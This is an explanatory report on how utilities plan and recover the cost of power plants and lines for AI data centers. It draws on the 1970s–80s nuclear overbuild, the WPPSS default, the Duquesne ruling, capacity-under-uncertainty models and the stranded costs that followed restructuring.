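# Stranded Power Infrastructure and Wrong Forecasts of AI Computing Demand

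## How grid investment is planned and paid for

The data centers that train and run AI models draw power on the scale of heavy industry. The largest planned campuses each need a gigawatt (GW, a thousand megawatts) or more, and one gigawatt is enough for about 750,000 homes (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2025, *Boom or bust*). *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) puts data centers at about 4.5% of US electricity use in 2024 and cites projections of 9 to 17% for 2030. Utilities have to order power plants and lines now, before they know where in that range demand will fall. If they build too much, some of the equipment can end up stranded, meaning it sits idle with most of its cost still unpaid. Building too little raises prices and leaves data centers waiting for power.

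Much of the difficulty is that chips have the shortest life of anything involved, while a utility may recover the cost of a power plant over 40 years. The hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta) spread the cost of their chips over roughly five or six years, Fortune (2026) reported in April. Investors disagree about whether that is honest. Some skeptics think an AI chip is worth running for only about three years, whereas Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, points out that Google Cloud kept one model in service until nine years after its launch. Even nine years is less than a quarter of the utility's 40, so the dispute hardly matters to a power planner. An owner can put new chips into an old building and keep drawing power, but each replacement requires a new decision about whether to stay and how much power to use.

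Data centers can be built faster than the infrastructure that powers them. Kury (2025), in *Data centers need electricity fast, but utilities need years*, estimates that a modern data center takes nine to 12 months to build, while the advisory firm Stout cites an International Energy Agency estimate of two to three years. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, the consultant Stephen Bessasparis gives about four years for a large gas plant, more than ten for an average overhead transmission line and nearly two decades for the most recent US nuclear expansion. Kury compares data centers with a textile mill, which takes about three years to build. A utility could start a gas plant to serve the mill on the day the mill's construction began, finish at about the same time, and have a paying customer at once. For a data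 center, the utility has to start a year or two before the customer starts building.

Data centers' power contracts are usually shorter than the life of the equipment that supplies them. Klaus and MacCarthy note that gas plants typically operate for 30 years, while the data centers they supply sign contracts for 10 or 15.

### From a connection request to a bill

A developer first asks a utility to connect a site. The request joins the interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for grid service, and engineers study how the new demand would affect the system. Forecasters also use the queue, so a data center's request for 100 megawatts (MW) in 2030 can add 100 MW to the utility's demand forecast, as Bessasparis explains in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Some requests never lead to construction, because financing falls through or because the developer has applied to several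 utilities for the same project and chooses the fastest.

Planners then use the forecast to decide what to build. They take the expected peak load, the highest demand the system must meet at one moment, and add a reserve margin for breakdowns and bad weather. With a 15% margin, for example, a 1 GW data center adds 1.15 GW to the capacity the utility must have. *Large Loads 201*, by Peluso, Sherwood and colleagues, calls this sum of peak forecast and reserve margin the central assumption behind the "necessary" investment in an integrated resource plan, the long-range plan that a utility files with its regulator. An error in the forecast therefore leads to an error in how much the utility plans to build.

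The regulator, usually a state public utility commission, has to approve the utility's plans for new power plants. In some states, accepting the overall plan also approves the plants in it, while in others the utility applies for each plant separately. Customers normally start paying for a plant through their rates once it is running, including the interest that built up during construction. Some commissions let a utility charge customers while the plant is still being built.

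The commission sets the rates in a rate case, a proceeding much like a trial, with testimony and cross-examination. It decides how much the utility may collect in a year, splits that sum among households, businesses and industry, and divides each share by expected sales to get a price. NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a guide for state commissioners, compares this to setting the size of a pie and then slicing it. Once the total is set, if one class pays a smaller share, the others pay more.

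A utility can easily assign a cost to a data center when the cause is obvious, as with a new substation at the data center's gate. Regional upgrades raise harder questions about who benefits, as Paullin's *Are data centers really paying their share?* (2026) reports from a dispute over a Google project in Indiana. The economist Severin Borenstein observes in the Energy Institute Blog's *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (2026) that even the substation could later serve other customers, and that spare capacity on a line has value to whoever would have used it next. This is why grid operators generally spread such costs over everyone.

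So far this describes a vertically integrated utility, which owns both power plants and lines and recovers the cost of both through regulated rates. In restructured regions, the utility owns only the lines. Independent companies build power plants with their own money and sell the output in a wholesale market, and no commission promises them a return. Households in these regions still pay for the lines through regulated charges, but they pay for the plants through the market price, which moves with supply and demand.

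Data centers can raise household costs more through wholesale power prices than through transmission charges. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models a case in which new data centers add 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) to a typical household's cost. Transmission accounts for 0.52 cents of that, and higher wholesale prices account for most of the rest. If the regulator leaves data centers out when dividing up the transmission bill, the transmission part rises to about 0.75 cents and the wholesale part doesn't change. The regulator can change how customers share the cost of transmission lines, but it has much less control over the price of power.

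### What a $2 billion plant costs its customers

The amount that a utility may collect in a year is its revenue requirement. Leaving taxes aside, the formula is:

**revenue requirement = operating cost + depreciation + (rate base × allowed return)**

Depreciation is the part of the original investment that customers repay each year. The utility earns its return on the rate base, which is the part they have not yet repaid.

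Take a plant that costs $2 billion, with a 40-year life and an allowed return of 8%, and ignore fuel and other operating costs. Depreciation is $2 billion divided by 40, or $50 million. The return is 8% of $2 billion, or $160 million. In the first year, then, customers owe $210 million, and about three-quarters of it is return. Each year the rate base shrinks by $50 million and the return by $4 million, so the second year costs $206 million. By the end of the tenth year customers have paid $1.92 billion, nearly the whole original price, and $1.5 billion of the investment is still outstanding. (Over the full 40 years they pay $5.28 billion.)

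Suppose the utility built this plant for one 1 GW data center. Running at full power all year, the data center would use 8.76 billion kWh, so a charge of about 2.4 cents per kWh would cover the $210 million. If it uses half of its contracted power and pays only for what it uses, it contributes $105 million, and the utility must recover the other $105 million elsewhere. If it uses nothing, the utility must recover the full $210 million elsewhere. If a million other customers covered the shortfall equally, each would pay $105 a year in the first case and $210 in the second.

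These are worst cases, because the utility may be able to sell the spare power, or use the plant for other growth and retire an older one. The cost takes time to reach other customers. Rates stay fixed between rate cases, so the utility's shareholders bear a sales shortfall first. At the next case, the utility can ask the commission to divide the same costs by the lower sales, so that other customers cover the gap from then on. Some states use decoupling, which adjusts rates for such shortfalls without waiting for a full case. The lag can also benefit the utility. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, accuses some utilities of combining new, higher costs with old, lower sales figures, which locks in rates that are too high once demand grows.

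The unrecovered part of an investment becomes a stranded cost when the demand or revenue that justified it disappears. If the data center leaves after ten years and nobody takes its place, up to $1.5 billion is stranded. A plant can stand idle without becoming a stranded cost if its customer owes a minimum bill whether or not it uses the power. Such protection used to be rare. *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by a data center company, acknowledges that other customers historically bore most of the risk when a large industrial user left.

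When the expected customer does arrive, other customers' rates can fall, because a grid with spare room has large fixed costs that the new customer helps to pay. Watten and colleagues studied this effect in US data from 2015 to 2024. Developers may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap, which would distort a simple comparison between states. To avoid this problem, the researchers used the length of the interstate highways planned for each state in 1947. They argue that, after accounting for population and economic output, this length affects where data centers are built but does not otherwise affect electricity prices. They found that a 10% increase in data center capacity lowered average residential rates by about 0.4%. For the average household between 2019 and 2024, that came to a 6% reduction.

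This finding is probably not a safe guide to what comes next. The highway plan is a fairly weak predictor of where data centers went, although the result held up under a statistical test designed for that problem. More importantly, in the model used by Watten and colleagues, new demand lowers average prices only if utilities can build freely and if the extra cost of producing power and keeping enough capacity is below what customers already pay on average. They caution that supply constraints could reverse the effect. Klaus and MacCarthy make a similar objection to an earlier study with similar findings. They argue that utilities had excess capacity in those years and that what is left cannot serve the current wave of data centers.

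### Two tests for an idle plant

Regulators have two ways of deciding whether customers must pay for a plant that nobody needs. In a prudence review, the commission asks whether the spending was reasonable given what the utility knew at the time. Under the "used and useful" test, it asks whether the plant is serving customers now. According to a ratemaking summary for the Wyoming Legislature (2023), property that fails the second test is excluded from the valuation on which the utility earns a return.

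A utility's investment can be prudent and still fail the "used and useful" test. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989) arose from a group of nuclear units that two Pennsylvania utilities and their partners set out to build in 1967, when forecasts pointed to rising demand. They canceled four of the units in 1980. An administrative law judge found their decisions reasonable and prudent at every stage, and the state commission let Duquesne recover its share, about $35 million, over ten years. But Pennsylvania had just passed a law that kept the cost of a generating facility out of rates until it was "used and useful in service to the public." The state's highest court held that the law ruled out recovery in any form.

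The U.S. Supreme Court let that stand. The Constitution protects a utility's investors from rates so low that they amount to confiscation, but within broad limits it lets states choose how to set rates. The justices also pointed to the law's limited effect on the companies' rates. The first yearly payment to Duquesne was $3.5 million, compared with revenue of more than $800 million. The justices might have been less willing to accept a loss large enough to threaten the company.

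Suppose the $2 billion plant is finished and the data center never comes. If the commission applies only the prudence test, and the forecast was reasonable when the utility made it, customers owe the full $210 million in the first year. If the commission applies "used and useful" strictly, customers owe nothing, and shareholders lose their $2 billion unless they can sell the plant or its output. The Pennsylvania commission's original approach fell between these two. It let utilities recover what they had spent on canceled plants but kept the plants out of the rate base, so the utilities earned no return on them. For the $2 billion plant, recovery over 40 years would cost customers $50 million a year.

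Both tests cost customers money. Investors who bear the risk of a bad forecast will want a higher return, and customers pay that return on every plant, including the useful ones. Under a pure prudence standard, a utility has less reason to doubt a forecast that the rest of the industry shares. Pennsylvania softened its position in 1985, when the legislature again allowed the commission to let utilities recover prudent spending on canceled units.

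### Why a utility may prefer to build

The formula also affects a utility's incentives, because a utility recovers fuel and wages at cost but earns a return on capital. In *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, Averch and Johnson (1962) showed that when the allowed return is higher than the return investors require, the company has a reason to use more capital than the cheapest way of doing the job would need.

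Suppose shareholders put up half of the $2 billion, about the usual share, and lenders put up the rest. If the commission allows shareholders a return one percentage point higher than they need, they gain $10 million in the plant's first year. If the utility had instead paid some customers to cut their use at peak times, it would normally have recovered the expense and earned nothing on it. So the plant can be better for shareholders even when it is worse for ratepayers, the customers who pay the regulated prices.

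Several studies in the 1970s found that utilities used too much capital, but economists long regarded the evidence as weak. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) uses four decades of US rate cases to revisit the question. It estimates that regulators have allowed shareholders a return one to five percentage points above the cost of equity, and that each extra point is associated with 3 to 4% more capital. Customers overpaid by about $7 billion a year on average. Most of that was the excess return on assets the utilities would have owned anyway, and a modest part came from additional building. In electricity, the extra investment also seems to have gone more into local distribution grids than into power plants. The study supports the suspicion that utilities overinvest, but it is weak evidence that they build surplus generation to earn the return.

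Data center requests may tempt utilities to build more than anything in those four decades did, because they provide a justification for very large plants. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) cites people working to screen out speculative projects, who say the utility profit model is one complication. Questioning a doubtful request works against a utility's own growth.

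### Too much power or too little

The two forecasting errors hurt different people, and who they are depends partly on how the region organizes its power supply.

| | Forecast too high | Forecast too low |
|---|---|---|
| **Utility shareholders** | Lose if the regulator refuses recovery, or if sales fall short before the next rate case | Miss the return on plants the utility did not build |
| **Ratepayers** | Pay for idle plants and lines wherever the regulator allows recovery | Pay higher market prices and face a greater risk of blackouts |
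| **Data center owners** | Hold idle chips and buildings if AI demand itself has fallen short; may lose little if they have only moved elsewhere | Wait for power, or pay more for it |
| **Competitive generators** | Earn lower prices on all their plants, with no ratepayers obliged to make up the loss | Gain from higher prices on the plants they already own |

Ratepayers are the only group that clearly loses whether a forecast is too high or too low. When it is too low, they can lose power. In August 2020, a heat wave pushed California's demand above what planners had allowed for, and this, along with other problems, led grid operators to order cuts that left nearly half a million people without power over two days. More often, ratepayers lose through higher prices. Borenstein points out in the Energy Institute Blog that when data centers raise demand relative to supply, money moves from everyone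 who buys power to everyone who sells it, and that making a data center pay for its own electricity does not reverse this. Markets ordinarily work this way. Gas exports also raise the price American households pay for gas, and nobody has proposed that exporters compensate them.

How an overly high forecast affects data center owners depends on its cause. A developer that asks three utilities for power but builds in only one's territory leaves the other two with inflated forecasts, at little expense to itself. If demand for AI computing falls short of the industry's expectations, however, owners may be left with computing capacity they can't use. The excess optical fiber that telecom companies laid in the 1990s was eventually used for internet traffic, but Arun, an analyst at the nonprofit Center for Public Enterprise, told Utility Dive that it was not clear what anyone could do with data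 centers full of unused AI chips.

Competitive generators have reason to be wary of building too much, partly because no regulator will protect them from losses. Another reason appears in the model in *AI for AI* (2026), where each plant an investor completes lowers the price earned by the investor's other plants. The most profitable rate of building therefore falls toward zero as capacity accumulates, even while new data centers keep arriving. A regulated utility has nearly the opposite incentive, since a larger forecast gives it more to build and more to earn on. A newcomer with no plants has less reason to hold back than the investor in the model, but it still has to persuade lenders to finance a plant whose main customers may not come. Some regions try to make that easier with capacity markets, which are auctions that pay suppliers in advance to be available in a future year.

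## Power plants built for demand that did not come, 1970 to 1989

From 1960 to 1972, US electricity demand grew by 7.1% a year, fast enough to double every decade. Most utilities made their forecasts by extending that trend, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984), part of a study of nuclear power for Congress. The forecasts left out economic growth and customers' response to prices, but this caused no problems for a long time. Bigger power plants lowered the cost of generating electricity, real prices fell for two decades, and people used more electricity.

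Between 1973 and 1982, growth averaged only 2.6% a year. In ten years, a system with a peak load of 10 GW would grow to almost 20 GW at 7.1% a year, but only to about 13 GW at 2.6%. A utility that built for 20 GW would own over 50% more capacity than it needed if the peak reached only 13 GW.

Higher prices account for much of the slowdown. Real electricity prices rose by about 4% a year from 1970 to 1982. Analysts at the time thought that a 10% price increase would cut demand by only 1 or 2% at first, but by 5 to 10% in the long run. At the long-run rates, prices rising by 4% a year would take two to four percentage points off demand growth, which actually fell by four and a half points. These estimates are rough, because they rest on data from before 1972 and nobody knew whether the long run meant four years or ten. Because demand responded slowly, a planner in 1975 would have seen only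 the small initial response to prices, mixed with the effects of a recession, and could reasonably have expected the old trend to return.

Partly because of the recession, investor-owned utilities generated less electricity in 1974 than the year before, which the industry was not used to. *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* (1994), from the federal National Renewable Energy Laboratory, adds three causes of lower demand for utility power in the 1980s: another recession that held back home building, new efficiency standards for appliances, and factories that generated more of their own power. By then, utilities themselves were offering customers incentives to save electricity.

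### Eight cuts in a row

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body that monitors whether the grid has enough capacity, published the utilities' combined ten-year forecast each year from 1974. NREL gives the growth rates from 1977 on. The table's last column shows the total ten-year increase each rate implies.

| Year of forecast | Forecast growth per year | Increase over ten years |
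|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% | 74% |
| 1979 | 4.7% | 58% |
| 1981 | 3.4% | 40% |
| 1983 | 2.8% | 32% |
| 1985 | 2.2% | 24% |
| 1989 | 1.9% | 21% |

The utilities lowered their forecast of demand growth every year from 1978 to 1985. Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989), in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, note that the forecasts had been too high and falling since the series began. The "fan" is the shape the successive forecasts make on a graph, where they spread out below one another like ribs. An unbiased forecaster should raise a forecast about as often as lower it, so eight cuts in a row suggest that planners gave up the old trend only gradually.

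National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts*, a study of the forecasts from 1974 to 1983, suggests that planners did not foresee the economic slowdown, and that they either expected high electricity prices to be temporary or underestimated how strongly customers would react to them. Misjudging customers' reaction to a utility's own rates is harder to excuse than misjudging the price of oil, which much of the world also did.

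Later forecasts were too low. Planners seem to have overcorrected after learning that demand was growing slowly. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball* (2004) found that NERC's forecasts from 1983 onward were consistently too low. NREL also reports that utilities raised their projections a little around 1990 because demand had exceeded them.

### What utilities built and canceled

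Power plants that utilities had started before the slowdown kept coming into service. The Office of Technology Assessment found that US generating capacity grew by almost 50% from 1973 to 1982, and that the average reserve margin rose from about 21% to a high of about 37% before falling to 33%. A margin of 15 or 20% was generally considered enough. Utilities still built far less than they had planned. The construction plans they published in 1972 were 25% too high for the late 1970s and 60% too high for the early 1980s.

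US utilities eventually canceled more than 120 reactor orders. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) counted the first 100, which made up 45% of the reactor capacity that utilities had ordered. Utilities had spent about $10 billion on these 100 units, nearly 7% of their spending on power plant construction from 1972 to 1982. They canceled only 39 units that would have burned coal, oil or gas. They also canceled or indefinitely deferred all 13 reactors ordered after 1975.

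Utilities cited lower demand forecasts as a reason for about half of the 100 cancellations. They cited trouble raising money for 44 and changing safety regulation for 37, often alongside other reasons. The Energy Information Administration cautioned that these explanations, which came from the companies themselves, might not be the true causes. Lower demand also made the other problems worse. A utility with falling growth and rising costs had to raise more money when its shares were already weak. By 1981, the average utility share sold for 70% of book value, so issuing new shares to pay for a plant diluted the existing ones. Canceling a plant that the utility would not need for years was an obvious way to avoid further dilution.

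The real cost of building a nuclear plant also rose more than fivefold between plants completed in 1971 and those due in the 1980s, compared with about threefold for coal plants, so an accurate demand forecast would not have saved all of the canceled reactors. But much of the country still burned expensive oil and gas for power in the early 1980s, and the Energy Information Administration thought that many of the canceled units would have paid for themselves by replacing it. Surplus power did not always reach the utilities that could use it, however. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, could not justify finishing at least four reactors, even though several utilities with which it had exchange agreements depended on oil and gas. By the start of 1983 it had not managed to sign a deal to sell them the power.

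### Five reactors in Washington State

The largest financial failure of the period was in the Pacific Northwest, where most power came from federal dams on the Columbia River. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells that power, expected demand to exceed what the dams could supply. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a consortium of publicly owned utilities, set out to supply the rest with nuclear power. It began borrowing for one reactor, Project 2, in 1971 and began building four more in 1975, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*.

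Bonneville had backed Projects 1, 2 and 3. The participating utilities bought the output, passed it to Bonneville, and received credit on their power bills, an arrangement called net billing. Bonneville then included the cost of the three reactors in the rates it charged across the region. For Projects 4 and 5, the utilities had to take on the debt without Bonneville, and many balked. According to Martorelli (2022), in the magazine Financial History, Bonneville's administrator, Donald Hodel, warned them in June 1976 that if they stayed out, the agency might be unable to meet their needs by mid-1983.

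Eighty-eight utilities signed, including OPALCO, a small electric cooperative that serves islands off the Washington coast. Its share of the debt came to about $45 million over 30 years, which would have raised its members' rates by 60%, according to OPALCO's *Washington Public Power Supply System Debacle*. Utilities of this size had little choice but to act on a forecast from the region's main supplier. Few had the staff to check it, and if it was right and they had refused to sign, they would have had no power to sell.

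Demand grew much more slowly than predicted, and the five reactors went far over budget. In 1982, the Supply System canceled Projects 4 and 5, which were 26% and 17% complete according to POWER (2018), and stopped work on Projects 1 and 3. It had sold $2.25 billion of bonds for the two canceled plants. The 88 utilities had promised to pay their shares whether or not the plants produced power, and customers who would get nothing for their money objected strongly. In April 1983, officials in the region reached a tentative rescue plan, but the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983) gave it little chance of final approval.

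In June 1983, the Washington Supreme Court released the state's public utility districts and cooperatives from their promise to pay for a plant's capability. According to Financial History, the court held that state law had never allowed this promise. They could buy electricity, but paying for capability meant guaranteeing the bonds of a plant they did not own. In August, the participants refused to send money for the interest due, and the Supply System announced the default. An SEC staff report to Congress (1988) called it the largest default of publicly issued securities in the history of US capital markets. The SEC closed its investigation without taking enforcement action. The Bond Buyer puts the bondholders' eventual recovery at about 10 cents on the dollar.

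But federal courts upheld the net-billing agreements that more than 100 utilities had signed for the other three reactors. An update in the Washington Public Power Supply System's *1985 Annual Report* (1985) records that the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear a further challenge in January 1986. Project 2 started operating in 1984 and still runs. The agency never finished Projects 1 and 3, and the Northwest Power and Conservation Council writes that the region's consumers will be paying debt service on unfinished reactors until 2044.

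One agency built five reactors on much the same forecasts. Bondholders lost most of their money on two of them, while ratepayers kept paying for the other three. Who paid depended on whether the promise behind the bonds held up in court, not on the quality of the forecasts. Neither the lenders nor the utilities had seriously doubted that the promise was enforceable when they signed.

### How regulators divided the losses elsewhere

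Most of the other canceled reactors belonged to investor-owned utilities, and state commissions decided who would pay for them. The Energy Information Administration studied the decisions for 21 sites where the loss exceeded $50 million. For 16 of them, at least one commission chose partial recovery. This usually meant that the utility was repaid but earned no return, as Pennsylvania's commission had first allowed for Duquesne. Repayment was most often spread over ten years.

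Investors who get all their money back without a return still lose, and they lose more the longer recovery takes. Suppose a utility has spent $100 million on a canceled plant and recovers $10 million a year for ten years. If investors could have earned 8% elsewhere, those payments are worth only $67 million to them on the day of the decision. If recovery takes 20 years, at $5 million a year, the payments are worth $49 million.

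Taxpayers paid a share too, because a utility could write off the whole plant against its taxable income in the year of cancellation. The Energy Information Administration estimated how much of the cost of a typical canceled plant each group would pay under partial recovery. These are its middle estimates, which depend on the interest rates it assumed.

| Recovery period | Investors | Ratepayers | Taxpayers |
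|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 5 years | 19% | 49% | 32% |
| 10 years | 28% | 30% | 43% |
| 20 years | 38% | 6% | 56% |

Ratepayers do surprisingly well in the last row, partly because payments far in the future have little present value and partly because tax deductions on the plant's interest costs had already lowered their rates during construction. Still, investors bear less than half of the loss in every row. The Energy Information Administration concluded that ratepayers and taxpayers, who had little or no say in planning the plants, had borne most of the cost of the cancellations.

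A few states let utilities recover either all of their investment in canceled reactors or none of it. New York consistently allowed full recovery, and Rochester Gas & Electric got back $129 million for its Sterling reactor. Oregon voters had passed a ballot measure against charging customers for property that was not serving them, and the state's commissioner made two utilities write off their investments in canceled reactors at their shareholders' expense. One of those reactors was the Supply System's Project 5, in which a private utility held a share. The commissioner partly offset the losses by letting the companies keep the gains from buying back some of their own bonds at a discount.

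Losses could also cross state lines. After the Tyrone reactor was cancelled, federal regulators approved a wholesale rate that passed most of the cost to Northern States Power in Minnesota. The Minnesota and North Dakota commissions refused to let the company pass that cost on to its customers. After much litigation, North and South Dakota allowed the charges, and Minnesota let the company collect the money subject to refund while the state's supreme court considered the case.

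Utility commissions in North Carolina, Oklahoma and Massachusetts let companies earn some return on canceled plants because they feared that the companies could not otherwise afford to serve their customers. A financially weak utility could therefore get better terms than a healthy one that had made the same mistake.

### Disallowances and the Supreme Court

Commissions also barred utilities from charging customers for part of the cost of finished plants, because they judged the spending imprudent or the capacity unnecessary. *Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior* (Lyon and Mayo, 2005) puts these disallowances at about $19 billion between 1981 and 1991. That is roughly twice what utilities had spent on the first 100 canceled reactors.

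Utilities argued that a state took their property without the just compensation the Constitution requires when it refused to let them charge customers for a prudent investment. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1989 in *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch*, the Pennsylvania case about four canceled reactors. Older cases had required rates to reflect the present value of a utility's property, and under that rule a canceled plant would have been worth nothing. The Court had dropped the requirement in 1944 without adopting another formula. In *Duquesne*, it repeated that courts should judge a rate order by its effect rather than by the theory behind it.

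By this standard, the utilities had a weak case. The commission had allowed Duquesne to earn 16.14% on its shareholders' equity, and the canceled plants equaled only 1.9% of its rate base. The justices pointed out that the commission could have let the company recover the cost of the plants and cut its allowed return enough to produce the same revenue, and nobody would have called that unconstitutional.

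The Court warned, however, that a state would raise "serious constitutional questions" if it switched arbitrarily between methods so that investors bore the losses on bad plants but never got the gains on good ones. Justice Scalia, joined by two other justices, added that courts might have to count all prudent investment when deciding whether a utility's overall return was fair.

### Why utilities stopped building

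Suppose a utility is considering a $2 billion plant, and investors see one chance in ten that the commission will disallow all of it. If the commission otherwise allows exactly the return investors require, the plant is worth $2 billion to them if it passes review and nothing if it doesn't, or $1.8 billion on average. They would therefore expect to lose $200 million by building it. To make up for the risk, the payments on a plant that passes review would have to be worth about $2.2 billion. A commission can provide this through a higher allowed return, and the Supreme Court presumed that Pennsylvania's did. But the utility has to trust future commissions to keep that premium when they set rates.

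Lyon and Mayo looked for signs that this trust had broken down. If utilities thought regulators were waiting until the money was spent and then refusing to let them recover it, every utility in a state with disallowances should have become more reluctant to invest, including those that had lost nothing. They compared investment by the utilities that had lost money and those that had not, and found little evidence of such opportunism. This suggests that utilities mostly saw disallowances as penalties for particular projects.

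Utilities had other reasons not to build. Many already had more capacity than they needed. In 1984, the Office of Technology Assessment expected utilities to avoid large new power stations for as long as possible and then choose coal. Five years later, Congress's auditors at the GAO (1989) found utilities still unwilling to order reactors, and blamed increased costs and strong public opposition. Disallowances probably strengthened this reluctance, but it is hard to say by how much, since a utility with a 33% reserve margin has little reason to build under any rules. Utilities returned to nuclear construction in the 2000s in only a handful of states, and they abandoned the two V.C. Summer reactors in South Carolina partway through.

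### How much to build when demand is uncertain

The forecast errors led planners to ask how much capacity a utility should build if nobody can predict demand accurately. The EPRI Journal (1978) described an "over and under capacity" model that the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research organization, had developed with utility planners and a consulting firm. Planners had usually picked a standard of reliability and looked for the cheapest way to meet it. The new model added the cost of blackouts to the cost of power plants and calculated the level of capacity with the lowest total. The National Regulatory Research Institute (1984), which advised state commissions, endorsed the same principle, that utilities should add capacity until the cost of any more outweighs the benefit.

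A simple version of the rule takes only a few steps to derive. Let Cu be the cost of having one unit of capacity too little, and Co the cost of having one too much. The utility is deciding whether to add one more unit to the capacity it already plans. With probability p, demand will stay below the planned level and the extra unit will sit idle, at a cost of Co. With probability 1 − p, demand will exceed it and the extra unit will prevent a shortage, which saves Cu. Adding the unit is worthwhile as long as (1 − p) × Cu is greater than p × Co. The utility should stop where the two are equal:

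**p = Cu / (Cu + Co)**

The utility should build enough capacity that demand will stay below it with probability Cu/(Cu + Co), where Cu is the cost per unit of shortage and Co is the cost per unit of surplus. If a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus, that probability is 3/4, and the utility should plan for the 75th percentile of its forecast.

Suppose peak demand in ten years is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 14 GW. An idle gigawatt costs $100 million a year and a missing one $300 million. The 75th percentile is 13 GW, and the average yearly costs confirm that this is the best choice:

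| Capacity built | Average cost of surplus | Average cost of shortage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 GW | $50 million | $150 million | $200 million |
| 13 GW | $112.5 million | $37.5 million | $150 million |
| 14 GW | $200 million | $0 | $200 million |

A utility that builds 13 GW will have idle capacity three times out of four. Some surplus is worth building because it avoids shortages that cost more, so a regulator can infer very little from an idle plant alone about whether the forecast or the decision was bad. A regulator looking back will still be tempted to call the plant a mistake, and under a strict "used and useful" test the utility will lose money on it.

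However, the rule doesn't help if the planner's whole range of growth forecasts is wrong. In 1972, a planner with a 10 GW system might have thought any annual growth rate from 6 to 8% equally likely. The 75th percentile would then have been 7.5%, which gives a peak demand of 20.6 GW after ten years. Even 6% growth gives 17.9 GW. At the growth rate that followed, demand would have reached about 13 GW.

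It also assumes that whoever chooses the capacity bears the full cost of either a surplus or a shortage. If investors bear only 28% of the cost of a surplus, as in the ten-year case above, but all of the cost of a shortage, their best choice becomes the 91st percentile, or 13.7 GW. If they bear all of the cost of a surplus but only a tenth of the cost of a shortage, because customers bear the rest, their best choice becomes the 23rd percentile, or 10.9 GW. The forecast and the total costs are the same in both cases. Regulators made roughly this change when they went from usually letting utilities recover their costs in the 1970s to disallowing some of those costs in the 1980s.

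Utilities also can't buy capacity one unit at a time. A large reactor of the period produced 1.1 to 1.3 GW, and many sites had two or more. Suppose the utility in the example has 11 GW and can add only a single 3 GW station. Staying at 11 GW costs an average of $350 million a year and going to 14 GW costs $200 million, so it should build, although it will almost certainly never need the whole station. The problem is worse for a small utility, since one reactor might exceed its entire demand. Utilities usually solved this by sharing plants. Duquesne and its partners planned seven reactors together, and the 88 utilities in the Northwest bought shares of two. Sharing made each utility's part affordable, but it also made the whole group depend on the same project and much the same forecast.

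Finally, the rule assumes that a utility decides once, when in practice it can wait and see. If the utility could cover a late rise in demand with a quickly built plant or purchased power, so that each missing gigawatt cost $150 million instead of $300 million, the ratio would fall to 60% and the utility should start with 12.4 GW instead of 13. Waiting helps most when new information is likely soon, and in the late 1970s each new NERC forecast was lower than the last. But a reactor could take up to 15 years to complete, by the GAO's estimate, so a utility that wanted one for 1990 had to commit in 1975, when the slowdown still looked like a recession. Coal plants took 40 to 50% less time, so a utility had several more years to see whether it would need one.

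## Internet forecasts, surplus gas plants and flat demand, 1996 to 2021

Utilities finished many of the reactors from the 1970s overbuild only in the 1980s, and their customers were still paying for them in the mid-1990s. By then natural gas was cheap, and new combined-cycle gas plants got more electricity from it by reusing waste heat. Spare capacity also held wholesale prices down. Factory owners saw wholesale power selling for much less than their utilities charged, and they wanted to buy it on that market. *The U.S. Electricity Industry After 20 Years of Restructuring* (Borenstein and Bushnell, 2015) argues that states were moved to open their power markets to competition more by this wish to escape the cost of old plants than by any hope of efficiency.

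### Customers pay for the old plants

If customers could leave, utilities would lose the revenue that was paying off their investments. *Electric Utilities*, a paper for the Congressional Budget Office (Cohen 1998), reports estimates of these stranded costs from $10 billion to $500 billion nationwide, with most between $100 billion and $200 billion. In one estimate, power plants made up about a third of the total. Another third was past expenses that state commissions had promised to let utilities collect later. The rest came from long-term contracts to buy power, many of which utilities had signed under a 1978 federal law meant to encourage small producers. Some states had based the contract prices on forecasts that oil would cost as much as $100 a barrel, but in 1998 it cost less than $15.

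The federal government regulates wholesale sales, in which one utility sells power to another for resale. In Order 888, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (1996) required utilities to carry competitors' power over their lines. It also let them recover stranded costs from wholesale customers who left, typically towns and cooperatives that had bought all their power from a larger neighbor. The formula was roughly:

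**stranded cost = (expected yearly revenue − yearly market value of the same power) × years of expected service**

Suppose a town buys 400 million kWh a year at 6 cents each and finds another supplier at 4 cents. If its old supplier could have expected to serve it for five more years, the town owes the 2-cent difference for that period. This comes to $8 million a year, or about $32 million today at a discount rate of 8%. The town could pay it as an exit fee or as a surcharge on the use of the old supplier's lines.

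To recover stranded costs from a departing customer, the supplier had to prove that it had reasonably expected to keep that customer. Hall (1997), in *Securitization and Stranded Cost Recovery*, explains that regulators presumed it had no such expectation if the contract let the customer leave after giving notice, though the supplier could try to show otherwise. A customer who thought the supplier had undervalued the power could try to find another buyer for it. Regulators fixed the customer's charge in advance and did not adjust it if market prices later changed.

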